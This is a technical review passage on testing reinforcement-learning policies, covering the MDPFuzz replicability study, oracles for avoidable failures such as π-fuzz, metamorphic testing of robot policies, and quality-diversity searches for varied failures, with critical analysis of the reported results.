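In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni's group first ran Pang and colleagues' own code and found bugs in two of the tasks. In Coop Navi, the pool stored references to the initial states instead of copies. The simulator kept changing the referenced states during the run, so the pool filled up with final states, in which the game was already won or lost. Mutating such a state usually gives a very short run. The code for this task also computed an altered state for measuring sensitivity but didn't use it. In BipedalWalker, the lines that ensure a mutation changes something were inactive, and about 20% of mutations left the course unchanged.

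The code also lacked most of the baselines needed to check the claim about unfamiliarity. It included a version without coverage guidance only for BipedalWalker, and that version was needlessly slow because it computed all the densities without using them.

The code calculated coverage differently from the published method, too. It capped each fraction in the formula at 1, as if densities were probabilities, although a density can be larger than 1. With the cap, a run's value can never rise from one step to the next. The code also adjusted the mixture models with a small part of each run instead of all of it, a choice Pang and colleagues defended as a reasonable compromise between speed and accuracy.

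Mazouni's group fixed the bugs, added the missing baselines and repeated the 12-hour experiments, allowing 24 hours for CARLA. The version without coverage found more failures in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Coop Navi, and the full version found more only in CARLA. One reason was speed, since outside CARLA the version without coverage completed as many tests as the full one in less than half the time. But it was also ahead from the start of fuzzing, so speed may not be the whole explanation.

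In Coop Navi, the bugs reversed the result. With them, the full version won, as in the original paper, which suggests that the bugs were already there when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments. The faulty mutations in BipedalWalker made no difference. Mazouni's group suspects that Pang and colleagues produced their baseline by switching off only the rule for keeping unfamiliar states, so the baseline still computed the densities. That would have hidden the baseline's speed advantage.

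### Starting again from the published method

Mazouni's group then rewrote both versions from the published description and compared them with random testing. They reused the four tasks and added CartPole, LunarLander and Taxi, in which a taxi picks up and drops off passengers on a grid. Every method had 5,000 tests per task, including those used to fill the pool. Because the number of tests was fixed, slow calculations no longer counted against coverage.

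MDPFuzz still found no more failures with coverage than without it in any of the seven tasks. The version without coverage found 175% more in ACAS Xu, although its results there varied widely between repetitions, and 33% more in CARLA. In the other five tasks the two versions were close. In every task except CARLA, measuring coverage more than doubled the total time, so MDPFuzz spent longer computing densities than running the policy.

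Coverage came out ahead in CARLA with the original code but fell behind with the rewritten version. The changes that Pang and colleagues made to the calculation may have helped, since the rewritten version doesn't include them. The difference may also be due to chance, because CARLA had only three repetitions and a tester can't control which way the simulator's vehicles turn at intersections.

The poor results don't seem to come from poorly chosen settings. Mazouni's group tried 20 combinations of the number of components in each mixture model and the weight given to new runs. No combination was best across the tasks, and most made little difference. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 also had little effect, because nearly all the densities were either close to zero or very large.

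The formula makes such extreme values likely. For a run of 100 states, it multiplies 99 fractions. If each is 1.2, the product is about 70 million, and if each is 0.8, it is less than one billionth. The density also depends on the units of measurement. Rewriting the 17 numbers in each state in units ten times smaller would divide the density of a 100-state CARLA run by $10^{1700}$ without changing the run. A fixed threshold on the density therefore can't have much meaning.

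Another, simpler problem may be that unfamiliar runs aren't necessarily dangerous, since a car can drive safely in many unusual ways. If the pool fills up with these safe runs, fewer mutations go to the low-reward states that are more likely to lead to a crash.

Both versions found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, so the rest of MDPFuzz seems useful. The experiments don't separate the effect of low reward from that of sensitivity, and either could explain most of the gain. The additional failures may also resemble one another. When Mazouni's group plotted the failing test states from CARLA and Coop Navi in two dimensions, those from random testing were widely scattered, while those from the fuzzers formed clusters. The evidence is weak for CARLA, because each test state has 406 numbers and a two-dimensional plot distorts the distances between states. Quality diversity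 search makes variety an explicit goal.

### A map of failures in LunarLander

LunarLander was the task where the fuzzers did no better than random testing, even though its failures were the rarest and guidance should have been especially valuable. With the ground fixed, only the two numbers that define the initial push can vary, so Mazouni's group could run the policy from 4 million evenly spaced pushes and plot every failure.

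About 0.5% of the pushes led to a failure, so 5,000 random tests should find about 25. Some regions of the map had many more failures than others, especially the lower right corner. Mazouni's group had suspected an even spread, which would have meant that no search could do better than chance. With the failures concentrated as they were, a search that reached the regions with more failures should have beaten random testing easily.

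Mazouni's group attributed the result to a limitation of searching by mutation but didn't investigate further. The rules of MDPFuzz suggest two possible causes. After sampling 1,000 states, MDPFuzz has at most 4,000 tests left, or about four mutations per sampled state. If each mutation moves a state only a short way across a map 2,000 units wide, few chains of mutations will get from a safe region to a dangerous one. And when a mutation leads to a failure, MDPFuzz records the failing state but doesn't mutate it again, even though more failures are likely nearby. It can reach those only by mutating nearby states that didn't fail, if it has kept them in the pool.

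Neither explanation has been tested. One experiment would be to return failing states to the pool and see whether the count rises. It probably would, but many of the new failures might be near copies of the old ones.

### Newer methods and the random baseline

Later fuzzers based on MDPFuzz have dropped its coverage model, according to *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. CureFuzz, by He and colleagues (2024), replaces it with a "curiosity" score. A method by Wang and colleagues (2023) saves time by stopping a run early if its states aren't varied enough.

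Several recent methods build on surrogates instead. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) introduces Indago-Nexus, which extends Indago by searching for varied test states as well as ones likely to cause failure. Xu and colleagues published DreamTest in October 2026. Indago's classifier predicts success or failure directly from a test state, whereas DreamTest learns from the training log how runs unfold. From a test state, it predicts the policy's actions and their consequences step by step until the run probably ends. It repeats this several times and averages the predicted failures into a score.

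DreamTest's evaluation includes random testing, as does the 2026 comparison of fuzzers by Kang and colleagues. In Parking, a task where the policy has to park a car without hitting others, each method could run the policy from 50 test states. Xu and colleagues counted only failures that were not already in the training log.

| Method | New failures in 50 tests |
|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.5 |
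| MDPFuzz | 0.5 |
| MDPFuzz without coverage | 0.7 |
| Indago-Nexus | 5.7 |
| Indago's classifier, best search | 11.2 |
| DreamTest, best search | 14.5 |

The surrogates have a large advantage here because they had learned from a log of about 5,000 training runs, while random testing and MDPFuzz started with no data. A developer who has kept the log can use it without extra work, but someone testing another company's policy may not have one. Fifty tests are also far too few for MDPFuzz, which needs a pool of test cases before it can begin to mutate them. The table is therefore consistent with the finding that MDPFuzz beats random testing with 5,000 tests.

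Xu and colleagues also identify two weaknesses in earlier evaluations of surrogates. First, a search that starts from recorded failures may find the same ones again, so the researchers count only new failures. Second, the policy keeps improving after a failure is logged, so it may no longer fail from that state. When they ran the finished parking policy on 4,547 logged test states, only 2% of the outcomes changed. But because failures were rare, those changes turned 71 recorded failures into successes, about 60% of all the recorded failures in the set.

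Guidance seems to matter less when failures are common. When Xu and colleagues reran logged test states, 1.4% led to failures in Parking, 6.6% in a humanoid balancing task and 12.8% in DonkeyCar, a driving game. If random test states fail at the same rates, 50 random tests should find about three failures in the humanoid task and six in DonkeyCar. The best DreamTest searches found 21.5 and 12.2 new failures respectively, or about six times and twice as many as expected from random testing. In Parking, where random testing was measured, DreamTest found about 29 times as many. The best competing surrogate in DonkeyCar found 6.8, only slightly more than expected from random testing.

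## Telling avoidable failures from unavoidable ones

A search guided by falling reward may find crashes that no policy could have prevented. MDPFuzz records these crashes along with the rest, so a developer who gets a list of 500 failures doesn't know how many better training could prevent.

To tell whether a failure was avoidable, the developer would need to know how the best possible policy would do from each test state. That requires solving the task itself, which is usually much harder than testing one policy. Eniser and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the policy's own results in different situations. If the policy succeeds in a difficult situation but fails in an easier one, the failure was avoidable.

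### Two definitions of an avoidable failure

Write $P^*_\varphi(s)$ for the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Eniser and colleagues call $s$ a bug in policy $\pi$ if

$$P_\varphi(\pi, s) > P^*_\varphi(s).$$

A car speeding towards a truck two metres ahead will crash with probability 1 under any policy, so the crash doesn't count against the policy being tested. If random traffic makes a crash unavoidable in 10% of cases and the policy crashes in 30%, the state is a bug. The policy accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points, although nobody can tell which individual crashes were avoidable.

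The other definition applies to a single run with a fixed seed $r$. The run $E_r.\sigma[\pi, s]$ is a "seed-bug" if it fails and another policy $\pi'$ would have succeeded from the same state with the same seed. This is much faster to check because it requires running the policy once per state instead of estimating a probability.

A failure that was avoidable under one seed doesn't prove that the policy chose badly. Suppose the car has to pick a lane before it can see where the next vehicle will enter the road. Staying in the right lane leads to a crash in one case out of ten, and moving left leads to a crash in the other nine. If the seed produces the one bad case, a policy that stays right crashes, and a policy that moved left would have survived. The run is a seed-bug, but the state is not a bug, because staying right was the best choice on average.

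Conversely, every bug produces a seed-bug under at least one seed, though a tester may not try that seed. This is because if the policy failed only with seeds where every other policy also fails, no policy could have a lower failure probability. The two definitions are equivalent in a game without randomness after the start, such as BipedalWalker.

### Why doing worse on an easier state proves a fault

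Metamorphic testing normally relies on a rule about how the output should change when the input changes. Eniser and colleagues cite driving tests with rules such as slowing down by 25% in rain. Writing such a rule requires knowing the right response, and for most tasks nobody knows the right action in every state. But it is often obvious that one state is easier than another. For example, a highway with one fewer car is easier to drive on, even if nobody knows the best way to drive on it.

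Eniser and colleagues call the easier state a relaxation of the harder one. Formally, $t$ relaxes $s$ if for every policy $\pi_s$ there is a policy $\pi_t$ such that, for every seed, $\pi_t$ succeeds from $t$ whenever $\pi_s$ succeeds from $s$. On the highway, $\pi_t$ can drive as $\pi_s$ does, as if the missing car were still there. The definition also fits tasks without obstacles, where adding fuel or postponing a deadline relaxes a state because a policy doesn't have to use the extra fuel or time.

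Suppose that $t$ relaxes $s$ and that the policy under test fails more often from $t$ than from $s$. Then $t$ is a bug, and the proof has three steps.

1. Take the policy that does best from the harder state $s$. By the definition of relaxation, some policy does at least as well from $t$, so $P^*_\varphi(t) \le P^*_\varphi(s)$.
2. The policy under test can't beat the best policy from $s$, so $P^*_\varphi(s) \le P_\varphi(\pi, s)$.
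3. By assumption, $P_\varphi(\pi, s) < P_\varphi(\pi, t)$.

Together these give

$$P^*_\varphi(t) \le P^*_\varphi(s) \le P_\varphi(\pi, s) < P_\varphi(\pi, t),$$

so the policy's failure probability from $t$ is higher than necessary. If it crashes in 10% of runs with an extra car on the road and in 30% without it, a failure rate of 10% or less must be achievable without the extra car. At least 20 percentage points of the risk are then avoidable. Nobody has to find the better policy to know that it exists.

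If the policy succeeds from $s$ but fails from $t$ with the same seed, the failure from $t$ was avoidable. Because $t$ relaxes $s$, some policy succeeds from $t$ with that seed.

The comparison can show that a failure was avoidable, but finding no inconsistency doesn't show that a failure was unavoidable. A policy that crashes from every state never does better in a harder state than in an easier one, so the comparison finds no fault in it. Because the method detects only inconsistencies, it needs a policy that already handles many situations well, and a small number of reported bugs doesn't by itself mean that a policy is good.

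### Three oracles on the highway

Eniser and colleagues derive three oracles from the proof. Each needs a program that makes a state slightly harder or easier. On the highway, the program adds a car at a safe distance from the policy's car or removes a random car ahead of it. In LunarLander it raises or lowers the ground, and in BipedalWalker it makes the terrain rougher or smoother.

The sampling oracle looks for bugs in the sense of the first definition. It runs the policy 50 times from a test state and counts the crashes. Then it adds a car and runs the policy 50 times from this harder version. If the harder version has fewer crashes, the oracle reports the original test state as a bug. Otherwise it goes back to the original state, adds a car in a different way and tries again, up to 500 times.

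The fixed-seed oracle runs the policy once. If the car crashes, the oracle adds a car to the starting state and repeats the run with the same seed, again up to 500 times. As soon as the policy avoids a crash with an extra car on the road, the oracle reports the original crash as avoidable.

The extended oracle starts from test states where the policy succeeds. It removes a car and repeats the run with the same seed. If the policy then crashes, that crash was avoidable. The oracle makes 500 attempts per test state and collects every failure it finds, so one test state can produce many reports. In Enişer's thesis it found about 16,000 avoidable failures on the highway and about 17,000 in LunarLander. Many of these are probably similar, because they come from small changes to the same starting states.

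All three oracles make one small change at a time. A large change would be uninformative, because a policy that fails in the original state would almost certainly fail in a much harder one, and a policy that succeeds would almost certainly succeed in a much easier one.

In the thesis, the fixed-seed oracle took 0.4 seconds per state in highway, 0.6 seconds in LunarLander, and 6.1 seconds in BipedalWalker. The sampling oracle took about 10 seconds per state in both highway and LunarLander.

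### How many avoidable failures the oracles found

The highway is simple enough that Eniser and colleagues could compute the best achievable result for each test state and compare their oracles with perfect ones. The table gives averages over eight repetitions of one day each. Eniser's later results used the same design, but with 30 runs per state instead of 50.

| Oracle on the highway | 2022 | 2025 |
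|---|---|---|
| Sampling oracle | 553.2 | 631.6 |
| Perfect oracle, all seeds | 588.7 | 650.1 |
| Fixed-seed oracle | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Perfect oracle, fixed seed | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| "Don't change the decision" rule, fixed seed | 40.3 | 38.5 |

In 2022, the sampling oracle reported 94% as many states as the perfect one, and the fixed-seed oracle reported 89% as many as its perfect counterpart. The simpler rule in the last row reports a failure if the policy chooses a different first action in the harder version and succeeds there. It misses every case where the policy goes wrong later in the run. It can also report a failure when the change of action is harmless, so Eniser and colleagues counted only its correct reports.

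A direct search had shown that at least half of the raw LunarLander failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have overstated the number of faults by a factor of two or more. Because there was no perfect oracle for this game, Eniser and colleagues checked the fixed-seed findings by running the policy 50 times from each reported state and 50 times from the harder version that had exposed it. In 98% of cases (99% according to the thesis), the policy crashed less often from the harder version, which they count as confirmation that the reported state is a bug in the full sense.

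That check uses estimates too, but chance can't explain a result of 98%. If there were no real difference between the two states, the harder one would come out ahead less than half the time. The check assumes that the "harder" state really is harder.

### When the easier state isn't easier

The relaxation relies on a person's claim that one state is easier than another, and the proof is valid only if that claim is true. In a deterministic game, the claim only has to be that the easier state can be solved if the harder one can. Smoothing the ground for the two-legged robot almost certainly meets that condition, even if the robot needs a different gait on the smoother course.

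Lowering the ground in LunarLander is less certain to help. Enişer argues that the decisions that avoid a crash on higher ground also avoid one on lower ground. But when the ground is lower, the craft is still in the air when it would have landed, and the policy has to keep flying it. The extra time usually helps, but a tumbling craft might reach the higher ground just when its legs point down, and rotate past that position before reaching the lower ground. If no policy could then recover, the oracle would report an unavoidable crash as a bug. Random walks produce many tumbling craft, so this could plausibly happen, though nothing in the results suggests that it is common.

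Enişer describes the oracles as close to perfect in both games where he could check them, one of which is LunarLander. He doesn't report how many of the flagged LunarLander states the direct search confirmed as avoidable. That number would help test the relaxation, because the search doesn't depend on the relaxation.

Traffic can cause a similar problem. If a simulator lets new cars enter wherever there is room, removing one car can make space for another in a worse place. If other drivers react to traffic, they may speed up when the tester removes a slow car. A tester who moves from the simple highway to a realistic simulator has to consider such effects for every change, and the effects become harder to rule out as the simulator becomes more realistic.

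If an added car makes a crash unavoidable, the policy fails in the harder version, and the oracle wastes a comparison but makes no false report. False reports arise when a change meant to make the task harder makes it easier.

### How noise can produce false alarms

The proof also needs exact failure probabilities, but the sampling oracle uses only estimates from 50 runs. It compares these estimates up to 500 times and stops at the first harder version that appears to do better. With so many attempts, one may appear better by luck.

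Neither Eniser and colleagues nor Enişer calculate how often this would happen, so the following figures are not theirs. Suppose every state, with or without the added car, has a failure rate of 10% that no policy can reduce. The policy then has no fault for an oracle to find. Suppose also that the first 50 runs give exactly the expected 5 crashes. The probability that 50 runs from another state give 4 or fewer is

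$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{50-k} \approx 0.43.$$

Each comparison therefore has a 43% chance of producing a false alarm. After ten comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.6%, and after 500 it is practically certain. Even if the first 50 runs happen to give only one crash, the oracle will still find a harder version with no crashes about 92% of the time.

A false alarm is likely even if the added car makes the road much more dangerous. If the car doubles the failure rate to 20%, a single comparison has only a 1.8% chance of producing 4 or fewer crashes, but the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 comparisons is still above 99.9%.

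The thesis chapter based on the ISSTA paper lowers the number of runs to 30, which makes each estimate noisier. It reports that limited experiments showed 30 runs to be reasonable. Like the workshop version, it leaves statistical confidence bounds to future work. Its threats to validity include the choice of games, the quality of the trained policies and the changes made to states, but not sampling error.

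The highway results suggest that false alarms were much rarer there than in this example. At the thesis's rate of one new state every 73 seconds, a day's pool contains about 1,200 states. The perfect oracle found bugs in 650 of them, which leaves roughly 530 without bugs. The sampling oracle reported 632 bugs. If most of the 530 had set off false alarms, it would have reported far more, unless it also missed a large share of the real bugs.

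The likely reason is that most of the faultless states were either safe or certain to end in a crash. If the policy never crashes from a state, the first count is 0 and no later count can be lower. If every policy always crashes from a state, the policy always crashes from the harder versions too. False alarms require a crash risk between these extremes that no policy can remove, which may be common in real traffic.

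Even so, the close agreement between 553.2 and 588.7 is weaker evidence than it looks. Eniser and colleagues state that everything the sampling oracle reports is also a bug according to the perfect oracle, and they derive this from the proof. However, the proof doesn't guarantee this when the probabilities are estimated. Some of the 553 reports could be false alarms that offset real bugs the oracle missed. A count of the states that both oracles reported would show whether this happened, but neither version of the work gives one.

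To make the oracle more reliable, a tester can use the 500 comparisons only to find a promising pair of states, then run the policy again from those two with new seeds. A thousand runs from each would reliably separate a failure rate of 15% from one of 10%. Using a stricter threshold instead would not be enough. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across 500 comparisons, a tester would normally allow each one a risk of 0.01%. In the example, even a harder version with no crashes in 50 runs would not meet that threshold, because luck alone produces such a result 0.5% of the time.

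The fixed-seed oracle doesn't have this problem, since it compares two definite outcomes rather than estimates. Its reports are correct under the fixed-seed definition if the relaxation holds and the simulator repeats runs reliably. But across up to 500 harder versions, the policy may eventually choose a different action and get through by luck, as in the two-lane example, in which case the crash was avoidable only with hindsight.

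Enişer designed another oracle for use during training. It compares one pair of states with several random seeds in succession and reports a bug only if the policy does better from the harder state every time. He wanted an oracle that was faster than the sampling oracle and less dependent on one seed, but the rule also reduces false alarms. If the policy fails independently 10% of the time from each state, it does better from the harder one 9% of the time with a given seed, but only 0.07% of the time with three seeds in a row. However, the rule also misses most moderate faults. If the policy fails 30% of the time from the easier state and 10% from the harder one, it does better from the harder state with all three seeds only about 2% of the time.

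### Oracles for planning tasks

Another way to show that a policy could have done better is to find a better solution. Steinmetz and colleagues did this in 2022 for AI planning, where a policy has to reach a goal at the lowest cost, for example by moving packages with as few trips as possible. They count a state as a bug if the policy's plan from there has a higher cost than the best one, or if the policy finds no plan although one exists.

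One oracle tries to improve the policy's plan with the planning tool Aras. Another tries every sequence of up to two actions, then lets the policy continue from the resulting state. Finding a better plan with either method shows that the policy's plan was not optimal, without any claim about which states are easier. The drawback is the time the search takes.

In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues combined this approach with relaxations and had a program derive the relaxations. The program analyses the description of a planning task and computes a number $D(s, t)$ for pairs of states. If $h^*(s)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan from $s$, then

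$$D(s, t) \le h^*(s) - h^*(t).$$

A value of 3 means that the lowest-cost plan from $t$ costs at least 3 less than the lowest-cost plan from $s$. If the policy's cost from $s$ is 10, some plan from $t$ costs at most 7. If the policy's cost from $t$ is 9, it therefore has a bug there, even though it did slightly better from the easier state. The oracles of Eniser and colleagues would have missed this bug.

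Even negative values are useful. With $D(s, t) = -2$, the state $t$ may be harder than $s$ by at most 2. If the policy needs 10 from $s$ and 15 from $t$, it wastes at least 3 from $t$.

Eisenhut and colleagues built two kinds of oracle that use this number. The "state-morphing" oracle works like π-fuzz, changing one variable of a test state and running the policy again. The "bound-maintenance" oracle stores the lowest known cost for every state it has encountered. Whenever a lower-cost plan is found for one state, the oracle uses $D$ to update the stored costs of the others, which can expose bugs in states tested much earlier. They tested both oracles on policies for standard planning problems. The figures show the percentage of test states that each oracle reported as bugs in four of the nine problem types.

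| Problem | Search | State-morphing | Bound-maintenance, no search | Bound-maintenance with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 84.1 | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 54.5 | 42.7 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Storage | 32.6 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 35.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 35.4 |

The direct equivalent of π-fuzz did poorly, partly because the policies ran so slowly that the oracle could test only ten altered versions of each state. Search alone did well, and the combination matched or beat every other oracle in eight of the nine problem types. These oracles raise no false alarms of the kind described above, because the tasks contain no randomness and the program derives $D$ without relying on a person's judgement.

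That certainty requires a formal model, since a program can't derive $D$ from a simulator. Eisenhut and colleagues also leave tasks with random outcomes to future work. The ISSTA paper's abstract says that identifying avoidable failures had "not been possible until now". This is fair for learned policies in simulators, but planning researchers with a model were working on the same problem.

### Testing a policy's own rules

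Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, use relations between situations differently. Their method, LEGIBLE, extracts rules from a policy's behaviour, extends them to similar situations and checks whether the policy does better when forced to follow them. In Pac-Man, for example, a policy may have learned not to go north when there is a wall to the north. Rotating this rule in steps of 90 degrees produces equivalent rules for the other three directions. If the average reward rises when the policy must follow all four rules, the policy had not learned the general principle of not moving into walls.

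This test doesn't depend on the relation being correct, because a bad rule just fails to raise the reward. When a rule helps, developers can use the improved policy, whereas π-fuzz shows only that a better one exists. But the result concerns average reward, so it doesn't show whether a particular crash was avoidable.

LEGIBLE tested between about 20 and 120 sets of rules per policy. In the six Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of these sets improved the reward significantly, compared with 0% to 2% when the researchers blocked or forced random actions. The results were less clear in five driving tasks, where 5% to 16% of the sets improved the reward significantly. Randomly generated rules revealed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE's did in three of the five. The researchers used a significance threshold of 5% for each set, so chance could produce positive results in up to 5% of sets, and the lowest driving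 result is no higher than that.

The gains from combining the successful rules are more convincing. In one driving task, combining them raised the average reward from 48.1 to 193.8, while training the policy for twice as long raised it only to 74.3. Tappler and colleagues describe their work as the first metamorphic testing approach for reinforcement learning, although π-fuzz appeared three years earlier.

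### Robots that follow written instructions

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested robot arms controlled by models that receive camera images and a written instruction such as "pick the apple". The usual oracle checks only whether the object ended up in the right place, so it doesn't detect collisions along the way. Valle and colleagues therefore used five metamorphic relations to compare the arm's path before and after a change to the test input.

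- Replacing the verb with a synonym should leave the path roughly the same.
- So should adding an object away from the target.
- So should changing the brightness of the light.
- Negating the instruction should change the path.
- Moving the target should change the path by a corresponding amount.

The experiment applied all five changes to each of 1,864 simulated runs in which the robot had completed its task, which gave 9,320 pairs. The number of violations depends on how far apart two paths can be before they count as different.

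| Distance threshold | Failed task only | Violated relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 20 cm | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

(The paper prints the 882 as "8882", but its own total shows which figure is right.)

The relations were violated in 77%, 48% and 25% of pairs. We can learn little about the robots from these percentages, because Valle and colleagues set the thresholds near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so about 80%, 50% and 20% of the distances would exceed them however good or bad the models were. The more useful finding is that the two oracles detect different kinds of failure. When two experts reviewed a sample of the failures, the path comparisons had mainly exposed collisions, unstable movements and needless detours, while the task check had mainly caught unfinished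 tasks.

A violated relation doesn't prove that a failure was avoidable in Eniser and colleagues' sense. A robot may reach the apple by a different path that is just as good, so Valle and colleagues call violations "potential faults". The stricter argument does apply to some cases in their data. Using a synonym or changing the brightness doesn't affect the physics of the scene, so the movements that completed the task before would complete it again. If the robot fails after such a change, and the simulator otherwise behaves the same, the robot could have succeeded.

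## Finding different kinds of failure

A list of 500 avoidable failures may describe only one problem. Suppose a driving policy misjudges cars that merge from the left. A thousand test states with slightly different speeds and positions can all lead to a crash for this reason, and once the developer has used one of them to find and fix the cause, the other 999 are of little use. Ten crashes with different causes are more useful because each gives the developer a separate problem to fix.

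Finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. When Huck and colleagues trained a simulated factory worker to collide with a mobile robot, they sorted the collisions by direction, speed and whether the robot's laser scanner had triggered. This gave nine possible types, or eight when the robot had no scanner. Varying the scanner and the starting positions created nine settings, for 78 combinations of setting and collision type. The worker trained on the riskiest moment of each run produced 62 of these combinations, and random movements produced 59. The trained worker's extra collisions were largely repeats of the same types.

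### Why distance between test states is not enough

π-fuzz's distance filter keeps its test states apart, but a policy can behave the same way from very different states. In LunarLander, a medium and a strong push to the left might both send the spacecraft off the left edge of the screen. Two almost identical pushes might land it on opposite sides of a ridge.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* measures the variety of starting states and of behaviour separately. It groups failing runs with similar paths into clusters, counts each cluster as one kind of failure, and calculates a score that is higher when failures are spread evenly over the clusters. It scores the starting states in a similar way. In the driving game DonkeyCar, the starting states found by Indago-Nexus were slightly less varied than those found by Indago (57 against 62, a difference that may be due to chance), but the paths that followed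 were about twice as varied (72 against 34).

In Parking, Indago-Nexus found fewer failures than Indago, with a median of 10 against 14.5, but more kinds of failure, 7 against 5. The number of failures is also a poor guide to the number of kinds when comparing versions of the same tool. In DonkeyCar, one version of Indago-Nexus found 50 failures of 6 kinds, and another found 31 failures of 5 kinds.

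### Searching for the worst run of each kind

Quality diversity search is a family of evolutionary algorithms that look for many good solutions with different behaviours. For example, it can find several policies that get a robot out of a maze by different routes. Each candidate receives a quality score and a position in a behaviour space, whose dimensions are a few measured features of the run.

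Mazouni and colleagues adapted the method to testing by keeping the policy fixed and varying the initial configuration $x$. Running the policy from $x$ gives a total reward $R(x)$ and a behaviour $b(x)$. For every behaviour $b$ in the behaviour space, the search tries to find

$$x^*_b = \arg\min_{x \,:\, b(x) = b} R(x),$$

which is the configuration that gives the lowest reward among those that lead to behaviour $b$. A low reward counts as high quality because the tester wants to find failures. A pass or fail verdict would guide the search poorly, since a run that nearly crashed would score the same as an easy one. The verdict matters only after the search, when the tester picks out the stored configurations that led to failures.

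### One landing in MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015, divides the behaviour space into a grid and keeps at most one configuration in each cell. For LunarLander, Mazouni and colleagues defined this space by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground, or just before it left the screen if that happened first. Their grid had 50 by 50 cells, so it could hold 2,500 configurations.

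The first 1,000 tests use random pushes to start filling the grid. After that, a test might go as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. The algorithm picks a stored push, 300 to the right and 200 down, and changes it slightly to 320 and 210.
2. The simulator starts the craft with the new push and the policy flies it. The craft touches the ground to the right of the landing pad at moderate speed, and the run earns a total reward of 140.
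3. The position and speed at first contact determine the cell, say column 31 and row 18.
4. If the cell is empty, the new push goes in. If it holds a push that earned 180, the new one replaces it. If it holds a push that earned 90, the algorithm discards the new one.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives pseudocode for the same procedure in the usual case, where the higher score wins. The new push competes with the push already in its cell, which may not be the one it was mutated from. A push that produces an unusual landing is therefore kept even if its reward is high, and later mutations can start from it.

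MAP-Elites can also keep failing pushes in the grid and mutate them further, so unlike MDPFuzz, it can search near a known failure.

A search for the lowest reward could fill its grid with crashes that no policy can avoid, but this is unlikely in two of the tasks that Mazouni and colleagues used. Every BipedalWalker course is passable. The evidence for LunarLander is indirect. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) allowed pushes up to 1.5 times as strong and report that another policy could land after every push that made the tested policy fail.

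### Novelty Search

Novelty Search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, ignores reward altogether. It scores a run by how much its behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours already stored. Mazouni and colleagues used the average distance to the three nearest ones,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} \lVert b(x) - b(x_i) \rVert,$$

where $b(x_1)$, $b(x_2)$ and $b(x_3)$ are those neighbours. The landing in the example would get a low score if the policy had already landed there at a similar speed many times, even if its reward was the worst so far. A perfect landing in an unusual place would get a high score.

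The argument for ignoring reward is that it may not show how close a run came to failing. If so, a search that tries as many different behaviours as possible could find failures that a search for low reward would miss. But it may also spend most of its time on unusual runs that are safe.

### How many failures the searches found

Mazouni and colleagues compared both algorithms with MDPFuzz and random testing in LunarLander, BipedalWalker and Taxi. They gave each method 5,000 tests per task and repeated every experiment with 10 seeds. For BipedalWalker, the behaviour features were the robot's average distance from the goal and average body angle over the run. For Taxi, they were the number of actions before pickup and the number between pickup and drop-off. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing.

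| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| LunarLander | up to +206% | up to +152% | no difference |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

Only MAP-Elites beat random testing in all three tasks. Novelty Search did best in BipedalWalker, but its results varied much more between seeds, probably because they depended heavily on the first random population.

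The LunarLander percentages are large partly because random testing found so few failures. At the failure rate in the same group's *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, random testing would find about 25 failures, MAP-Elites up to about 77, and Novelty Search up to about 63. That is still a clear improvement, and it supports the idea that continuing to search near known failures helps in this game, but it isn't proof, because MAP-Elites differs from MDPFuzz in several other ways.

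### Were the failures more varied?

Mazouni and colleagues measured variety by placing the runs from every method on the same grid and counting the filled cells. MAP-Elites filled 7% (Taxi) to 14% (LunarLander) more cells than random testing. Novelty Search filled up to 20% more in LunarLander and about as many as random testing in the other two tasks. MDPFuzz matched random testing in all three.

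They then counted only the cells that contained at least one failure. In LunarLander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more of these cells than random testing did, and Novelty Search filled 138% more. The number of failures rose by similar percentages, so the searches found more kinds of failure mainly by finding more failures.

In BipedalWalker and Taxi, no method differed significantly from random testing in the number of failing behaviours. Novelty Search found 56% more failures in BipedalWalker, but they therefore included few or no new kinds, at least as measured by distance from the goal and body angle. Only the LunarLander results support the claim that quality diversity search finds more varied failures.

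This measure also favours MAP-Elites, which tries to fill the grid used to judge it. As a check, Mazouni and colleagues measured the average distance from each run's final state to its three nearest neighbours. On LunarLander, the quality diversity searches did worse than random testing, with the final states of their failing runs up to 30% closer together.

They attribute this to the behaviour features, which describe only the first contact with the ground. The policy may set the craft down in many different places, then slide it towards the pad and hit the same edge of the terrain each time. The grid counts these as different failures, but a developer who wants to know why the craft crashed may see only one.

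The number of failures could also account for some of the drop, because MAP-Elites found about three times as many as random testing. Tripling the number of points scattered at random over a fixed, flat area brings them about 42% closer to their neighbours on average. The effect is smaller when the states differ in more than two ways. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of failures from each method before measuring the distances.

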